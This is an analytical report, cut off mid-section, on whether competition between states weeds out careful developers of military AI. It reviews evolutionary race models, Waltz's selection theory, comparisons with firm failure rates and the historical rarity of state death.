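# The rarity of state death and the weakness of evolutionary selection for reckless states

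## The claim that competition drives out careful states

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to identify targets, steer drones, defend computer networks and advise commanders. A state can test such a system at length before deploying it, build in safeguards and have people check what it does. This takes time, and a state with a military rival may feel that it has none to spare.

Suppose two rivals develop the same kind of weapon. One spends two years on trials, while the other skips them and has the weapon in service two years sooner. The state that tested loses ground because its rival wins a border clash, or gets its way in a crisis because both sides expect it to win. The same thing happens with later weapons, until the rival takes over the slower state or the slower state gives up its caution to keep pace. After many years of this among many states, only those that skip the safety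 work remain. What governments want hardly matters, since those that want safety do not last. The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors have built mathematical models of technology races in which, under some conditions, players who skip safety work do take over.

Safety-cutting here means skipping testing, safeguards or human checks on a military AI system to field it sooner. A reckless state does this, while a careful state accepts slower development to avoid it. The claim is that competition among states turns a world with both kinds of state into one where all are reckless. This mechanism comes from evolutionary biology, where competitors die all the time, but states have hardly ever died since 1945.

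### Selection, elimination and social learning

Selection occurs when a trait becomes more or less common because its bearers survive, multiply or are imitated at a different rate from others. It requires variation in the trait, a difference in success that the trait itself causes, and retention of the trait over time. The political scientist Miles Kahler, according to notes on his work at adambrown.info, uses a similar definition from the economist Richard Nelson, which requires a source of variation, a mechanism that winnows it, and enough inertia to keep the survivors as they were.

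Variation is the easy part. If every state tested thoroughly, or none did, competition would have nothing to sort.

The difference in success needs more care, because bad luck can look like selection. *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall 2022) gives the example of a predator that happens to catch a fast gazelle instead of a slow one, which doesn't show that slowness is an advantage. Fitness is a matter of probability, and a single outcome can be improbable. Biologists call changes that result from such accidents drift. The world has only about two hundred states, so a handful of deaths among them could easily be due to chance.

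Selection also requires retention, meaning that a trait must stay with its bearer long enough for its advantage to add up. Genes make this possible in animals, and social scientists have proposed routines and institutions as the equivalent for organisations. For states, Rendall suggests lasting material resources and strategic culture, by which he means beliefs and preferences about international relations and the institutions that embody them. A habit of testing military software would presumably be maintained by procurement rules, the authority of a test office and officers' training. A new government can change much of this within one term. Safety-cutting may therefore be a less stable trait than, say, a large coal reserve or an imperial ideology, and if states keep adopting and abandoning it, selection for it will be weak.

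Selection can work through elimination, which removes states, or through social learning, in which states copy others. In a system of five careful and five reckless states, if reckless neighbours annex two of the careful ones, three of the remaining eight states are careful. The careful share has fallen from 50 to 37.5 per cent, though no surviving government has changed its mind. If instead all ten states survive, but two careful governments see a reckless neighbour doing well and adopt its methods, three of the ten are careful, or 30 per cent.

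Copying moved the share further in this example, and it needed no conquest. But it also depends on a decision, and governments can reverse decisions. The two converts may go back to testing after a neighbour's untested system fails badly. The two annexed states have no such option. (States could in principle also spread a trait by multiplying, as animals do, but this seldom matters at the top of the system. Rendall counts the United States, a former British colony, as the only indisputable case of one great power that came out of another.)

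### Rewarding, tempting and enforcing

The story of the two rivals contains three separate statements, which are easy to run together.

Competition rewards skipping safety work if a state that skips it ends up better off than if it had done the work. But the state may end up worse off, because an untested system may fire on the state's own troops or fail on the first day of a war, and the damage may outweigh a two-year head start.

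Competition tempts states to cut back on safety if their governments believe they will gain by doing so or suffer if they don't. This claim is about beliefs and motives. It can be true even when cutting back on safety brings no reward, because a government may overestimate its rival's progress or underestimate the chance of an accident.

If competition eliminates states that refuse to cut safety, only states that cut it will survive, regardless of what governments believe. Even states whose governments fully understand the risks and refuse on principle would disappear.

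Only enforcement depends on state death or something with the same effect. Reward requires a gain and temptation requires a belief, so both can exist even if no state ever dies. This difference matters a good deal for policy. Under temptation alone, a government that resists loses something by its caution but survives, and it can still bargain with its rivals and point out what went wrong with their systems. Under enforcement, its restraint is worse than useless because it lets others take over without changing how the contest ends.

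Enforcement by elimination also depends on a testable condition, that careful states have a higher death rate than reckless ones. The death rate is the share of existing states that disappear in a year. The gap between the two rates must be wide enough to change the mix of states while the technology is still taking shape.

### How the idea travelled from firms to states

The idea that competition disciplines states whether or not their leaders understand it comes mainly from Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) modelled the international system on a market. Waltz assumed that states live under anarchy, with no authority above them, and that they want above all to survive. He did not assume that they act rationally, and relied on selection where other theories rely on reason. States that follow successful practices tend to rise, he argued, and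 the others "fall by the wayside".

Rendall traces this reasoning to a debate in economics. In the second quarter of the twentieth century, evidence accumulated that firms do not maximise profit by calculation. Managers had other goals besides profit, several people usually shared in a decision, and some critics doubted that a firm in an imperfect market could work out its marginal costs and revenues. Armen Alchian replied in 1950 that economists did not need to assume that firms make these calculations. Firms that happen to make profits survive, whatever their intentions, and profitable behaviour comes to prevail. Stephen Enke compared the survivors to houseflies that are inside a warm house on a cold night but are no cleverer than the flies dying outside. Milton Friedman added that even if habit or chance guided businesses, the market would eliminate the unprofitable ones.

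Waltz cited none of the three, but Rendall finds their influence unmistakable, and the parallels are close. Alchian insisted that his theory could predict which types of firm would prevail but not which particular firms would survive. Waltz likewise denied that his theory could predict the foreign policy of any one state. The same limit applies to the claim about military AI. It has to be judged by the rates at which careful and reckless states survive, because one careful state's fall would not confirm it, nor would its survival for decades refute it.

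The analogy between states and firms is weakest on death rates. Waltz acknowledged this in the same book, remarking that few states die while many firms do. Edith Penrose had already objected in 1952 that the comparison with biology exaggerates competition even among firms, since nothing guarantees that more firms will be founded than the market can support. Rendall points out that this objection applies even more strongly to states, since Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive despite having very little in common.

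Enforcement can fail in markets too. Rosa Luxemburg made the enforcement claim about firms run by their own workers, arguing that they must adopt the exploitative methods of their capitalist competitors or go broke. The research that Rendall reviews suggests otherwise. Worker-run firms give more priority than ordinary firms to keeping people employed, and may also give more weight to workplace safety. They are rare, but this seems to be because few people found them, and their failure rate appears to be no higher than that of ordinary firms. Many last for decades, perhaps because workers who share in the earnings put in more effort and need less supervision. So a practice that reduces profit in one way can persist under real competition if it brings some other advantage. Careful testing might give a state such an advantage if it yields weapons that work.

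Waltz expected competition to favour states that put expedience before ideology, limit their dependence on other states and stay out of cooperation when their partners would gain more. He said nothing about cutting safety, so anyone who uses his theory to predict corner-cutting in military AI is adding a step that has to be defended separately.

### Two senses of "reckless state"

The added step is easy to miss because international relations scholars use "reckless states" to mean something else. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer (2009) applies the phrase to great powers whose foreign policy makes no strategic sense. Rational states sometimes make mistakes with serious consequences because their information is poor, but a reckless state ignores relevant information or attends to irrelevant factors, often because a domestic interest group or influential individual has captured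 its policy. His examples include Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany, all of which tried to dominate their regions although this is unwise according to Waltz's theory.

A state can be reckless in one of these senses but not the other. A government with no intention of attacking its neighbours might rush an untested air-defence system into service, and an aggressor might test its weapons carefully because it means to use them. Cutting safety isn't necessarily foolish in Mearsheimer's sense either, since a government might decide, on good evidence, to accept the risk of an accident rather than the risk of falling behind.

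The two literatures also differ on whether selection favours recklessness. In Waltz's theory, as Mearsheimer reads it, competition works against reckless states because they usually suffer for their folly, sometimes enormously. Rendall argues that the contest for great-power rank often favours risky aggression such as Russia's war on Ukraine. In the race models, competition favours a different kind of recklessness, cutting safety, under certain conditions. A finding about what happens to aggressors therefore does not by itself show what happens to states that skip safety tests.

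### The argument in five premises

The case against enforcement runs as follows.

1. Enforcement needs elimination, or a substitute for it. This is largely a matter of what the word means, but the race models bear on it, because their results depend on whether the losing players vanish or stay in the game and copy the winners.

2. States are rarely eliminated. The relevant evidence is the record of business failures set beside the record of state death, which the political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines as the formal loss of a state's control over its own foreign policy to another state. The premise has to hold for the coming decades as well, so it also matters whether advanced AI would make conquest easier.

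3. The few deaths that occur do not fall on careful states in particular. Histories of the states that died bear on this, above all on whether their policies doomed them or their position did. Many candidates are buffer states, which lie between two rivals.

4. The selection that results is slower than the development of AI. Given a death rate and a guess at how much safety-cutting lowers it, simple arithmetic yields the number of years that elimination would need to change the mix of states. One can then compare that with the pace of the technology.

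5. No substitute does the same work. The candidates are copying among states, the loss of great-power rank, the fall of rulers whose states survive them, and the fear of defeat, which can change policy without a single death. Rendall supplies a direct challenge here. He grants that few states die and replies that remaining a great power is hard.

If all five hold, competition may still reward safety-cutting and may tempt governments badly, but it does not take the choice away from them.

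The argument depends more on some premises than on others. Elimination fails to enforce recklessness if state deaths are rare, since even a strong bias against careful states would then take a long time to show. It also fails if deaths are common but fall on careful and reckless states alike, because the mix would stay roughly the same. Either condition is enough, so the case against elimination can survive if one of them is false. The fifth premise allows no exceptions, because a single working substitute for elimination would restore enforcement. Copying is one possible substitute, and it can happen as quickly as a cabinet can change its policy.

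## How reckless players take over in evolutionary race models

Much of the evolutionary work on AI races builds on a model that Han, Pereira and colleagues set out in *To regulate or not* (2019). The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which members of a population play a game against one another and strategies that earn more become more common. The players could be companies or countries, since each has only a strategy and a payoff.

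### The race

Two players compete to be the first to dominate some field of AI, which takes W steps of development. In each round, a player either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Following them reduces the player's payoff by c and moves the player forward one step, while ignoring them avoids this reduction and moves the player forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. A player who is always safe therefore needs W rounds, and one who is always unsafe needs W/s.

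The winner receives a large prize B, which the two players split if they finish together. Each round also brings a small benefit b from products developed along the way, which the players share in proportion to their speed. A player who works unsafely risks a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. The probability of this setback is p_r for a player who ignores safety in every round, and half that for one who ignores it half the time. Han and colleagues also include a chance that others discover the unsafe work and reject the product, in which case the player loses that round's benefit.

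Players follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe player starts safely, then copies its opponent's previous move.

In an example with values from the paper, the prize is 10,000, the race is 100 steps long, the unsafe speed is 1.5 steps a round, and an unsafe player has a 0.6 probability of a setback. Two safe players finish together after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 a round. An unsafe player facing a safe one wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds, or 150 a round, but keeps it only 40% of the time, so it averages 60 a round. Its safe opponent earns almost nothing. Two unsafe players split the prize after about 67 rounds, which gives each 75 a round, and the risk of a setback reduces this to an average of 30.

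| Payoff per round | Against a safe player | Against an unsafe player |
|---|---|---|
| Safe player | 50 | about 0 |
| Unsafe player | 60 | 30 |

These figures leave out b and c. With the paper's values of b = 4 and c = 1, and no chance of discovery, including them would add at most one point to any figure.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. A player earns more by ignoring safety whatever its opponent does, getting 60 instead of 50 against a safe opponent and 30 instead of 0 against an unsafe one. But if both players ignore safety, they earn 30 each, when they could have earned 50 each by both being safe.

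In many repeated games, players can escape the dilemma by reciprocating, and the conditionally safe strategy tests whether this works in a race. In a short race it hardly helps. The conditional player works safely in the first round and falls half a step behind an unsafe opponent. It then retaliates by working unsafely too, but both players now move at 1.5 steps a round, so the gap never closes and the opponent still takes the prize.

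### Where safety loses

A population of safe players is better off than a population of unsafe ones if B/2W is greater than (1 − p_r) × sB/2W. The prize and the number of rounds cancel out, which leaves

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

With s = 1.5, everyone gains from universal safety once the setback probability exceeds 0.33.

Safe play may still fail to spread. To find out when it does, Han and colleagues ask which is more likely, that one safe newcomer eventually converts an unsafe population or that one unsafe newcomer converts a safe one. In a large population this comes down to which strategy earns more when half the players follow each. Safety wins if B/2W is greater than (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sB/2W), which simplifies to

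p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5 this threshold is 0.78.

The two thresholds divide setback probabilities into three zones. The compliance zone lies above 0.78, where safety is best for everyone and also spreads. The innovation zone lies below 0.33, where unsafe work spreads and everyone gains from it. In the dilemma zone between them, all players would be better off in a safe population, yet unsafe play takes over. The worked example, with a setback probability of 0.6, falls in the dilemma zone. A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds, to 0.67 and 0.89 at s = 3.

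The innovation zone describes companies better than armies. When p_r is 0.2, two unsafe players earn 60 each, compared with 50 each for two safe players, because the unsafe pair collect their halves of the prize after 67 rounds instead of 100. Two firms that bring a product to market early may both profit this way. Two hostile states that both field a weapon a year early haven't obviously gained anything, since each wanted an advantage over the other. If they gain nothing from both moving faster, universal safety is better for both at any level of risk, and the dilemma zone extends down to zero risk.

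Around the upper threshold, the starting mix of safe and unsafe players also matters. The paper's payoffs imply that at p_r = 0.7, safe players in a large population out-earn unsafe ones only if they make up more than about 82 per cent of it. At the threshold of 0.78 they need half, and at 0.9 they need 18 per cent. Below 0.67 they earn less in any mix. So a few safe players among many unsafe ones earn less even where the risk is high enough for safety to prevail in an evenly split population.

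These results apply to a short race, in which the prize spread over the rounds is worth far more than the benefit from any one round. If the race takes a million rounds, the same prize is worth a hundredth of a point per round, and the per-round benefit b matters most. Safe and conditionally safe players then take over at a setback probability of 0.6. Selection can even favour too much caution. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance of discovery, the conditionally safe strategy has the edge over the unsafe one from a setback probability of 0.25 upwards, although the population would earn more by taking risks until that probability reached 0.5. The takeover by reckless players therefore depends on a decisive prize within reach. A government that expects one great breakthrough in military AI is in the short race, while one that expects decades of upgrades with no finish line is closer to the long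 one.

Races with more teams are worse for safety, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones and a larger group is more likely to contain one. With N teams, the upper threshold becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. This is 0.78 for two teams, as before, and 0.94 for five. The lower threshold does not change.

Han and colleagues also let a setback harm the unsafe player's rivals. This changes neither threshold in a short race, because a safe player who is losing to an unsafe one has almost nothing to lose. A setback can only take away what a player has earned, so the model cannot represent an accident, such as an unintended war, that leaves a state worse off than losing the race would.

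### What it means for unsafe play to spread

No player in this model dies. The population has 100 members in the paper's calculations, and it has 100 when the unsafe strategy has taken over. What changes is the strategy that each member follows. From time to time a player compares its payoff with another's and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the other player's payoff minus its own and β is the selection intensity.

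In a large population split evenly between safe and unsafe players, a safe player earns 50 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 25. An unsafe player averages 45. With this difference of 20 and the paper's β of 0.1, a safe player that compares itself with an unsafe one switches with a probability of about 0.88. An unsafe player that compares itself with a safe one switches with a probability of only 0.12, so most switches are from safe to unsafe.

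| β | Chance that the safe player switches when the difference is 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | almost 1 |

At β = 0 payoffs have no influence, and every comparison is a coin toss. This is drift. One strategy will still end up taking over the whole population, but only by luck, and a lone unsafe player among 99 safe ones has a 1 per cent chance of being the one whose strategy prevails. With β = 0.1 and the payoffs of the example, the paper's formula puts that chance at about 65 per cent. A lone safe player in an unsafe population has practically no chance at all. (The first unsafe player appears through what the modellers call mutation, meaning that players occasionally try a strategy at random.)

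A value of β has meaning only in relation to the units used to measure payoffs. Restating payoffs in cents instead of dollars makes every difference a hundred times larger, so keeping the behaviour the same requires dividing β by a hundred. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, set β to 1, but they add up a player's payoffs over all its opponents, whereas the 2019 paper takes an average. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, use 2 as their reference value and find that 0.01 fits their volunteers' choices best, in a race for a prize of 100. Comparing these values of β would not show which population is under stronger selection. Choosing a β for states would first require a unit for a state's success in an arms race.

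The copying rule matters to both sides of the argument about enforcement. The objection that states almost never die doesn't apply to this model, because reckless players take over by being copied and would do so even if every state lasted for ever. The terminology makes this easy to miss. Modellers call a payoff "fitness", and Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, attributes the outcome in two of the zones to "natural selection", though the process there is imitation.

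Citing the model as proof of enforcement is also a problem, because a player who refuses to copy keeps playing on a low income and is never removed. More importantly, Han and colleagues assume copying rather than derive it from evidence about how governments behave. For the formula to describe armed forces, a government would have to see how well a rival's programme does, accidents included, and adopt the rival's methods in response. It would also need more than one observation. The 60 that an unsafe player earns against a safe one is an average over outcomes of 150 and zero, so a government watching one rival in one race sees only one of those outcomes and could draw the wrong lesson from either. Whether states copy one another in this way is an empirical question that the model leaves open.

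### Two rivals instead of a hundred players

The military case that people worry about most is a contest between two great powers, and results for 100 players need not carry over to it. The paper's formula for average payoffs works for a population of any size Z, and it allows for the fact that no player races against itself. If k players are safe, a safe player meets k − 1 safe opponents and Z − k unsafe ones, so its average payoff is

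[(k − 1) × (payoff against safe) + (Z − k) × (payoff against unsafe)] / (Z − 1).

Suppose the setback probability is 0.9, well inside the compliance zone. An unsafe player now earns 15 against a safe opponent and 7.5 against an unsafe one. In a large, evenly split population, safe players average 25 and unsafe players about 11, so copying favours safety. With only one safe and one unsafe player, Z is 2 and k is 1, so the first term is zero. The safe player earns about 0 and the unsafe player 15. At β = 0.1, the safe player copies the unsafe one with probability 0.82. The calculation is this report's own, based on the paper's formula, and Han and colleagues do not present it as a finding.

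The direction of copying reverses because playing safe is an advantage only when safe players meet each other, and here there is only one. The setback probability makes almost no difference. With the small per-round terms included and no chance of discovery, it would have to exceed about 0.996 for the safe player to come out ahead. The reversal occurs only in very small populations. With two safe and two unsafe players, the safe players average 16.7 and the unsafe players 12.5.

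Two great powers need not race recklessly, because the takeover in the two-player case depends on whether governments judge their programmes by their own payoff or by whether they are ahead of their rival. The unsafe player beats its rival but earns only 15, much less than the 50 it would have earned by staying safe. A government that cares about its own payoff and believes its rival will stay safe therefore has good reason to stay safe too. If it expects the rival to cut safety, it does better to follow, earning 7.5 instead of nothing, so both outcomes are stable. A government that copies whoever is ahead abandons safety even though this makes both sides poorer.

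The calculation also depends on what happens to the prize after a setback. In the model the prize vanishes, so the safe player gets none of it even though it is still in the race. In a war, however, a state whose untested weapons failed would probably lose ground to its careful enemy. If the safe player collected the whole prize whenever the leader failed, it would earn 90 and the unsafe player 15. It would then earn more than a single unsafe rival whenever the setback probability exceeded 0.6. How far the model applies to military AI therefore depends partly on who benefits from an accident.

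### Unequal players, punishment and reward

In the 2019 model, every player can meet every other and all have the same influence, which isn't true of states. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed the players on networks, where they race against and copy only their neighbours. On a regular grid with four neighbours each, the results hardly changed. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many connections and most players have few, unsafe play became much less common in the dilemma zone, though it didn't disappear. Hubs tended towards safety in short races. When the researchers made the most connected players always play safe, many of the others followed, and converting a small minority was enough to produce most of the effect.

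A hub's payoff in these simulations is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, so hubs look more successful partly because they play more. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each payoff by the number of neighbours, the results went back to nearly what they had been among equal players. The earlier finding sounds encouraging for a world in which a few powers set the pattern, but it would carry over to states only if a power looked more successful to its imitators the more rivals it had. That isn't obvious, because a state that faces many rivals at once may look overstretched.

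Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, let safe players punish an opponent who has just ignored safety. Punishment slows down both players. If both lose at least as much speed as the unsafe player has, neither can finish, and the punishing strategy prevails throughout the dilemma zone. A weaker punishment that slows both equally secures safe play only in the upper part of that zone, where the risk is greatest. When punishment slows the opponent a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses unsafe work in the innovation zone, where everyone would have gained from it, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

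A rewarding player instead speeds up a safe opponent by slowing itself down. The upper threshold then becomes 1 − (1 + gain − loss)/(3s), where gain is the speed the opponent gains and loss is the speed the rewarding player gives up. With a gain of 3, a loss of 1.5 and s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. Rewarding players remain rare because a safe player who accepts rewards and gives none always does better. They still help, since unsafe players who copy them often move on to ordinary safe play. Rewards also leave the innovation zone unchanged, so they are the less harmful choice when nobody knows how large the risk is.

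For states, export controls and sabotage would be punishments, and shared technology among careful allies would be a reward. Both change the balance between careful and reckless states without eliminating any of them. They require a careful state to be able to influence how fast its rival moves, so the results may not apply to a rival that can do without its trade and technology.

Han mentions another variant in which players can choose to commit to a safety agreement, and only those who sign and then break it face sanctions. This produced good outcomes without over-regulation. Courts can hold companies to such commitments, but states under anarchy, in Waltz's sense, would have to impose the sanctions themselves.

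### Models with states as players

Recent work in this line still models the players as companies. Volunteers played companies in the 2026 experiment, and language models did the same in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends the race to more than two competitors. Han groups AI companies and nations together as "development teams". According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all arms races, although advanced AI may allow several solutions to coexist and institutions may favour cooperation over competition. This criticism applies with some force to states, which can hold comparable weapons for decades without either side winning a final prize.

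Researchers who do model states have mostly treated them as calculating their best move rather than copying other players. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examines what makes two states more or less willing to cut corners on safety as they race to deploy a technology that endangers both. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) treats the race towards AI with general abilities as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China. *IAEA Solution* (2022), which draws on models of arms races, notes in a footnote that the evolutionary approach of Han's group does not model the actors' strategic choices.

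States that calculate their interests can still end up cutting safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes two rival economies, each of which measures its security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows capability growth, a side that pauses for safety loses security while its rival carries on, so both reduce safety to the minimum. This doesn't require either side to copy the other or disappear. But accidents don't reduce security by this measure, so the result follows almost immediately from the assumption that safety work slows capability growth.

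*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) does include the danger in its model. Two states compete to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the probability that humans lose control of it depends on how much safety work the winner has done. In this model, self-interest can lead both states towards a moratorium. The paper acknowledges that its model is also simplified. There are only two players, the race stops as soon as one succeeds, and each nation acts as a single rational actor, although its ruling party is also trying to stay in power at home.

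## How often firms and states disappear

In the race models, players who do badly change their methods and keep playing. Whether states face the kind of elimination that firms can face in markets depends first on the share of firms and the share of states that disappear each year.

### Why exit matters to economists

In Friedman's 1953 version of the argument, a firm that covers its costs can keep paying its staff and suppliers, and one with a surplus can also expand. A firm that loses money has to live on savings or loans until both run out. The methods of profitable firms therefore govern a larger share of the market each year, even if their owners found those methods by luck. Alchian had made a somewhat weaker claim, that a firm only has to make a profit, not the largest possible one, and can survive by being less wasteful than its competitors.

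The economist Sidney Winter objected in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) that luck can select good methods only if survivors keep the methods that saved them. Suppose that 50 of 100 firms use a wasteful method, and that each year a tenth of the wasteful firms close and all the other firms survive. If every firm keeps its method, about 17 wasteful firms are left after ten years, and their share has fallen from 50 to 26 per cent. But if each firm tosses a coin every January to choose its method, about half the firms are wasteful in the tenth year, just as in the first, even though wasteful firms have closed every year.

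Exit also has to be frequent relative to the changes that counteract it. New firms may bring the wasteful method back as fast as closures remove it. Prices or technology may also change so that a method that was wasteful a decade ago is now thrifty, in which case the earlier closures removed the wrong firms.

### How many firms disappear

About a fifth of private establishments in the US close within a year of opening, and about half close within five years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Of those that opened in the year to March 2013, 34.7 per cent were still operating ten years later, which means that an average of about 10 per cent of the remaining establishments closed each year. The risk of closing falls with age, to roughly 7 per cent a year between the fifth year and the tenth.

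An establishment is a single place of business, so these figures include a death when a chain closes one shop, even if the chain stays in business. They don't include a takeover as a death, because the bureau keeps tracking an establishment when its owner changes.

*The Mortality of Companies* (2015), by Madeleine Daepp and her co-authors, studied more than 25,000 North American companies that were publicly traded at some time between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group had disappeared a decade later, regardless of their industry or their age at the start. A half-life of ten years means a loss of about 6.7 per cent a year. If markets select for fitness, a company that has survived thirty years of competition should be safer than one that has survived three, so it is odd that age made no difference. One explanation is that fitness doesn't last, because the methods that worked in one decade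 fail in the next.

This study, like this report, counts takeovers as exits. When a rival buys a company, the company leaves the stock exchange, but its staff may carry on working as before, and the buyer may even have wanted it for its methods. Geoffrey West, one of Daepp's co-authors, reports in his book *Scale* (2017) that mergers and acquisitions accounted for about 45 per cent of the disappearances, while bankruptcy and liquidation accounted for only about 9 per cent. Applying that 9 per cent to the yearly exit rate of 6.7 per cent puts a listed company's yearly risk of going bust at around 0.6 per cent. The true figure must be somewhat higher, since many other companies left the records for reasons that West does not break down, and some of them had surely failed.

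So even in markets, elimination in the strict sense is less common than talk of survival suggests. But conquest is a kind of takeover, so if annexing a state counts as eliminating it, buying a company should count too. That makes 6.7 per cent the fairer figure to compare with the record of states.

### What counts as a dead state

Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, still defines state death as the loss of formal control over foreign policy to another state. A coup does not count, because the new rulers continue to conduct the country's foreign policy. Losing a province does not count either. Somalia had no working central government for years after 1991, but it did not die in this sense because no other state took over its foreign policy.

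Calculating a death rate also requires a list of the states that could have died. The usual starting point is Correlates of War's *State System Membership (v2024)*, which lists the states in existence from 1816 to 2024. Our World in Data's *Sovereign state* gives the criteria for inclusion. Until 1919, a country needed at least half a million people and diplomatic recognition from both Britain and France. After that, it needed either membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations, or the same minimum population and recognition from two major powers.

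The early rule leaves out many places that governed themselves until a European empire took them over. Fazal describes how Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab. Many Indian leaders saw the treaties as recognition, but Britain never opened diplomatic missions there and often invaded later. Including all such places would raise the nineteenth-century death rate, perhaps by a lot.

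Fazal's totals differ between works. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) was the first systematic study of the rate and causes of state death, and her book *State Death* (2007) returned to the subject. Knowt's unsigned study notes on the article give its count as 50 deaths, 35 of them violent, among 202 states. Scholars usually cite the book for 66 deaths, 50 of them violent, among 207 states. The book's figures fit better with the 2022 essay, which says that about a quarter of all states suffered a violent death at some point before 1945. Violent deaths amount to 24 per cent of states in the book's count, compared with 17 per cent in the article's.

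According to the publisher of *State Death*, half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. This fraction is much larger than the other figures but compatible with them, because the states of 1816 have been at risk for two centuries, whereas most of today's states are less than seventy years old. Many of the missing countries were also small German and Italian states that disappeared when Germany and Italy unified.

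### The record up to 1945

From 1816 to 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, by Fazal's reckoning, which comes to about 43 deaths. Paraguay lost its independence in 1870 after a war against Argentina and Brazil, and Japan annexed Korea early in the twentieth century after wars with China and Russia. She adds that there were about a third as many states then as now. With 195 today, that means about 65, and over 130 years they lived through 8,450 state-years, a state-year being one state existing for one year. The death rate is therefore

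43 ÷ 8,450 = 0.51 per cent a year.

The weak point in this calculation is the average of 65 states, since the world had fewer recognised states in the early nineteenth century than in 1939. If the true average was 45, the same number of deaths gives an annual death rate of 0.74 per cent. Under these two averages, a state's chance of dying in a given year was between one in 200 and one in 135.

State deaths cluster in time. In 1940 alone, Germany occupied Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg, and the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The average is one death every three years. Most of these eight states returned. Fazal finds that about half of all states that have died violently since 1816 were later resurrected, and that nationalist resistance to the occupier was an important predictor of resurrection. State death is therefore less final than bankruptcy,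 since bankrupt firms seldom return.

### Hard cases after 1945

The count for the years since 1945 is so small that it depends on a handful of decisions.

South Vietnam is the clearest case of conquest. North Vietnam's army took Saigon in April 1975, and the two countries formally became one the next year. Fazal treats this as territorial conquest, while the Center for Systemic Peace, which compiles data on political violence, lists Vietnam among the "(re)unifications", with Germany and Yemen. Both descriptions are accurate, because each government had claimed to represent the whole country. South Vietnam belongs among the violent deaths because it lost control of its foreign policy to another state by force.

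Kuwait lost its independence for about seven months after Iraq invaded in August 1990 and announced its annexation within days. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out early the next year. This should count as a state death but not as a removal of traits from the system, since the same ruling family returned to power.

East Germany also died in 1990, peacefully. Its parliament voted to join the Federal Republic, which took over its foreign relations on 3 October. This meets Fazal's definition of state death, though not the violent version of it, and looks more like the purchase of a failing company than a conquest. The West German armed forces dissolved the East German army and kept only part of its staff. If that army had a distinctive way of testing its weapons, little of that practice would have survived. A state can therefore lose a competition so badly that it disappears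 in peacetime. East Germany, however, lost because its economy failed, its citizens were no longer willing to stay and its Soviet protector was no longer willing to intervene.

The Soviet Union fits the definition poorly because no outside power took control of its foreign policy when it broke up into fifteen states in 1991. Russia kept the Soviet Union's seat on the Security Council and its nuclear weapons, and appears on the Correlates of War list as the same state under another name. Some counts still include break-ups as deaths. Fazal's 2004 article appears to do so, since the notes on it list dissolution as a type of state death.

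Occupations are the hardest cases to classify. Fazal counts some of them as violent deaths, including those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, although the United States wanted to topple the regimes and left the borders alone. She contrasts conquest with the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia in 1978, in which the invader installed a friendly government and claimed little or no land. All of these countries stayed on the map, but at least Iraq lost its military institutions when the American-led occupation authority disbanded the army in 2003. Kuwait did disappear from the map when Iraq annexed it, but it later got its institutions back.

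### How far the death rate fell

On the narrowest reading, two states have died violently since 1945, South Vietnam and Kuwait. Adding Afghanistan and Iraq makes four. A broad reading also counts mergers and break-ups. The mergers were Syria's with Egypt in 1958, Zanzibar's with Tanganyika in 1964, and those of the two Yemens and the two Germanys in 1990. The break-ups were those of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. Counting one death for each merger or break-up brings the total to eleven.

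The number of states has roughly tripled over the same period, and most of the increase came before 1980, so 150 is a fair average. Over the 80 years from 1946 to 2025 this gives 12,000 state-years. Dividing as before,

2 ÷ 12,000 = 0.017 per cent a year,

and the other two counts come to 0.033 and 0.09 per cent. If the old rate of 0.51 per cent had continued, about 61 states would have died.

If state deaths occur independently of one another, the fall is far too large to be due to chance alone. Two observed deaths are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true expectation of 0.24 to 7.2, and even 7.2 deaths would mean a rate of only 0.06 per cent a year, about an eighth of the old one. In the abstract of her 2004 article, Fazal reports a more careful statistical analysis, which allows for power, alliances and buffer position and finds that violent state death "virtually ceases after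 1945". According to Knowt, this effect amounts to a yearly risk about 0.06 times the earlier one, or one seventeenth. The rough division above implies between a fifteenth and a thirtieth.

State deaths cluster in general wars, as they did in 1940, so they are not independent events. There has been no general war since 1945, so the low rate of state death since then is strong evidence about the periods between general wars but weak evidence about what would happen during one.

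### Why conquest became rare

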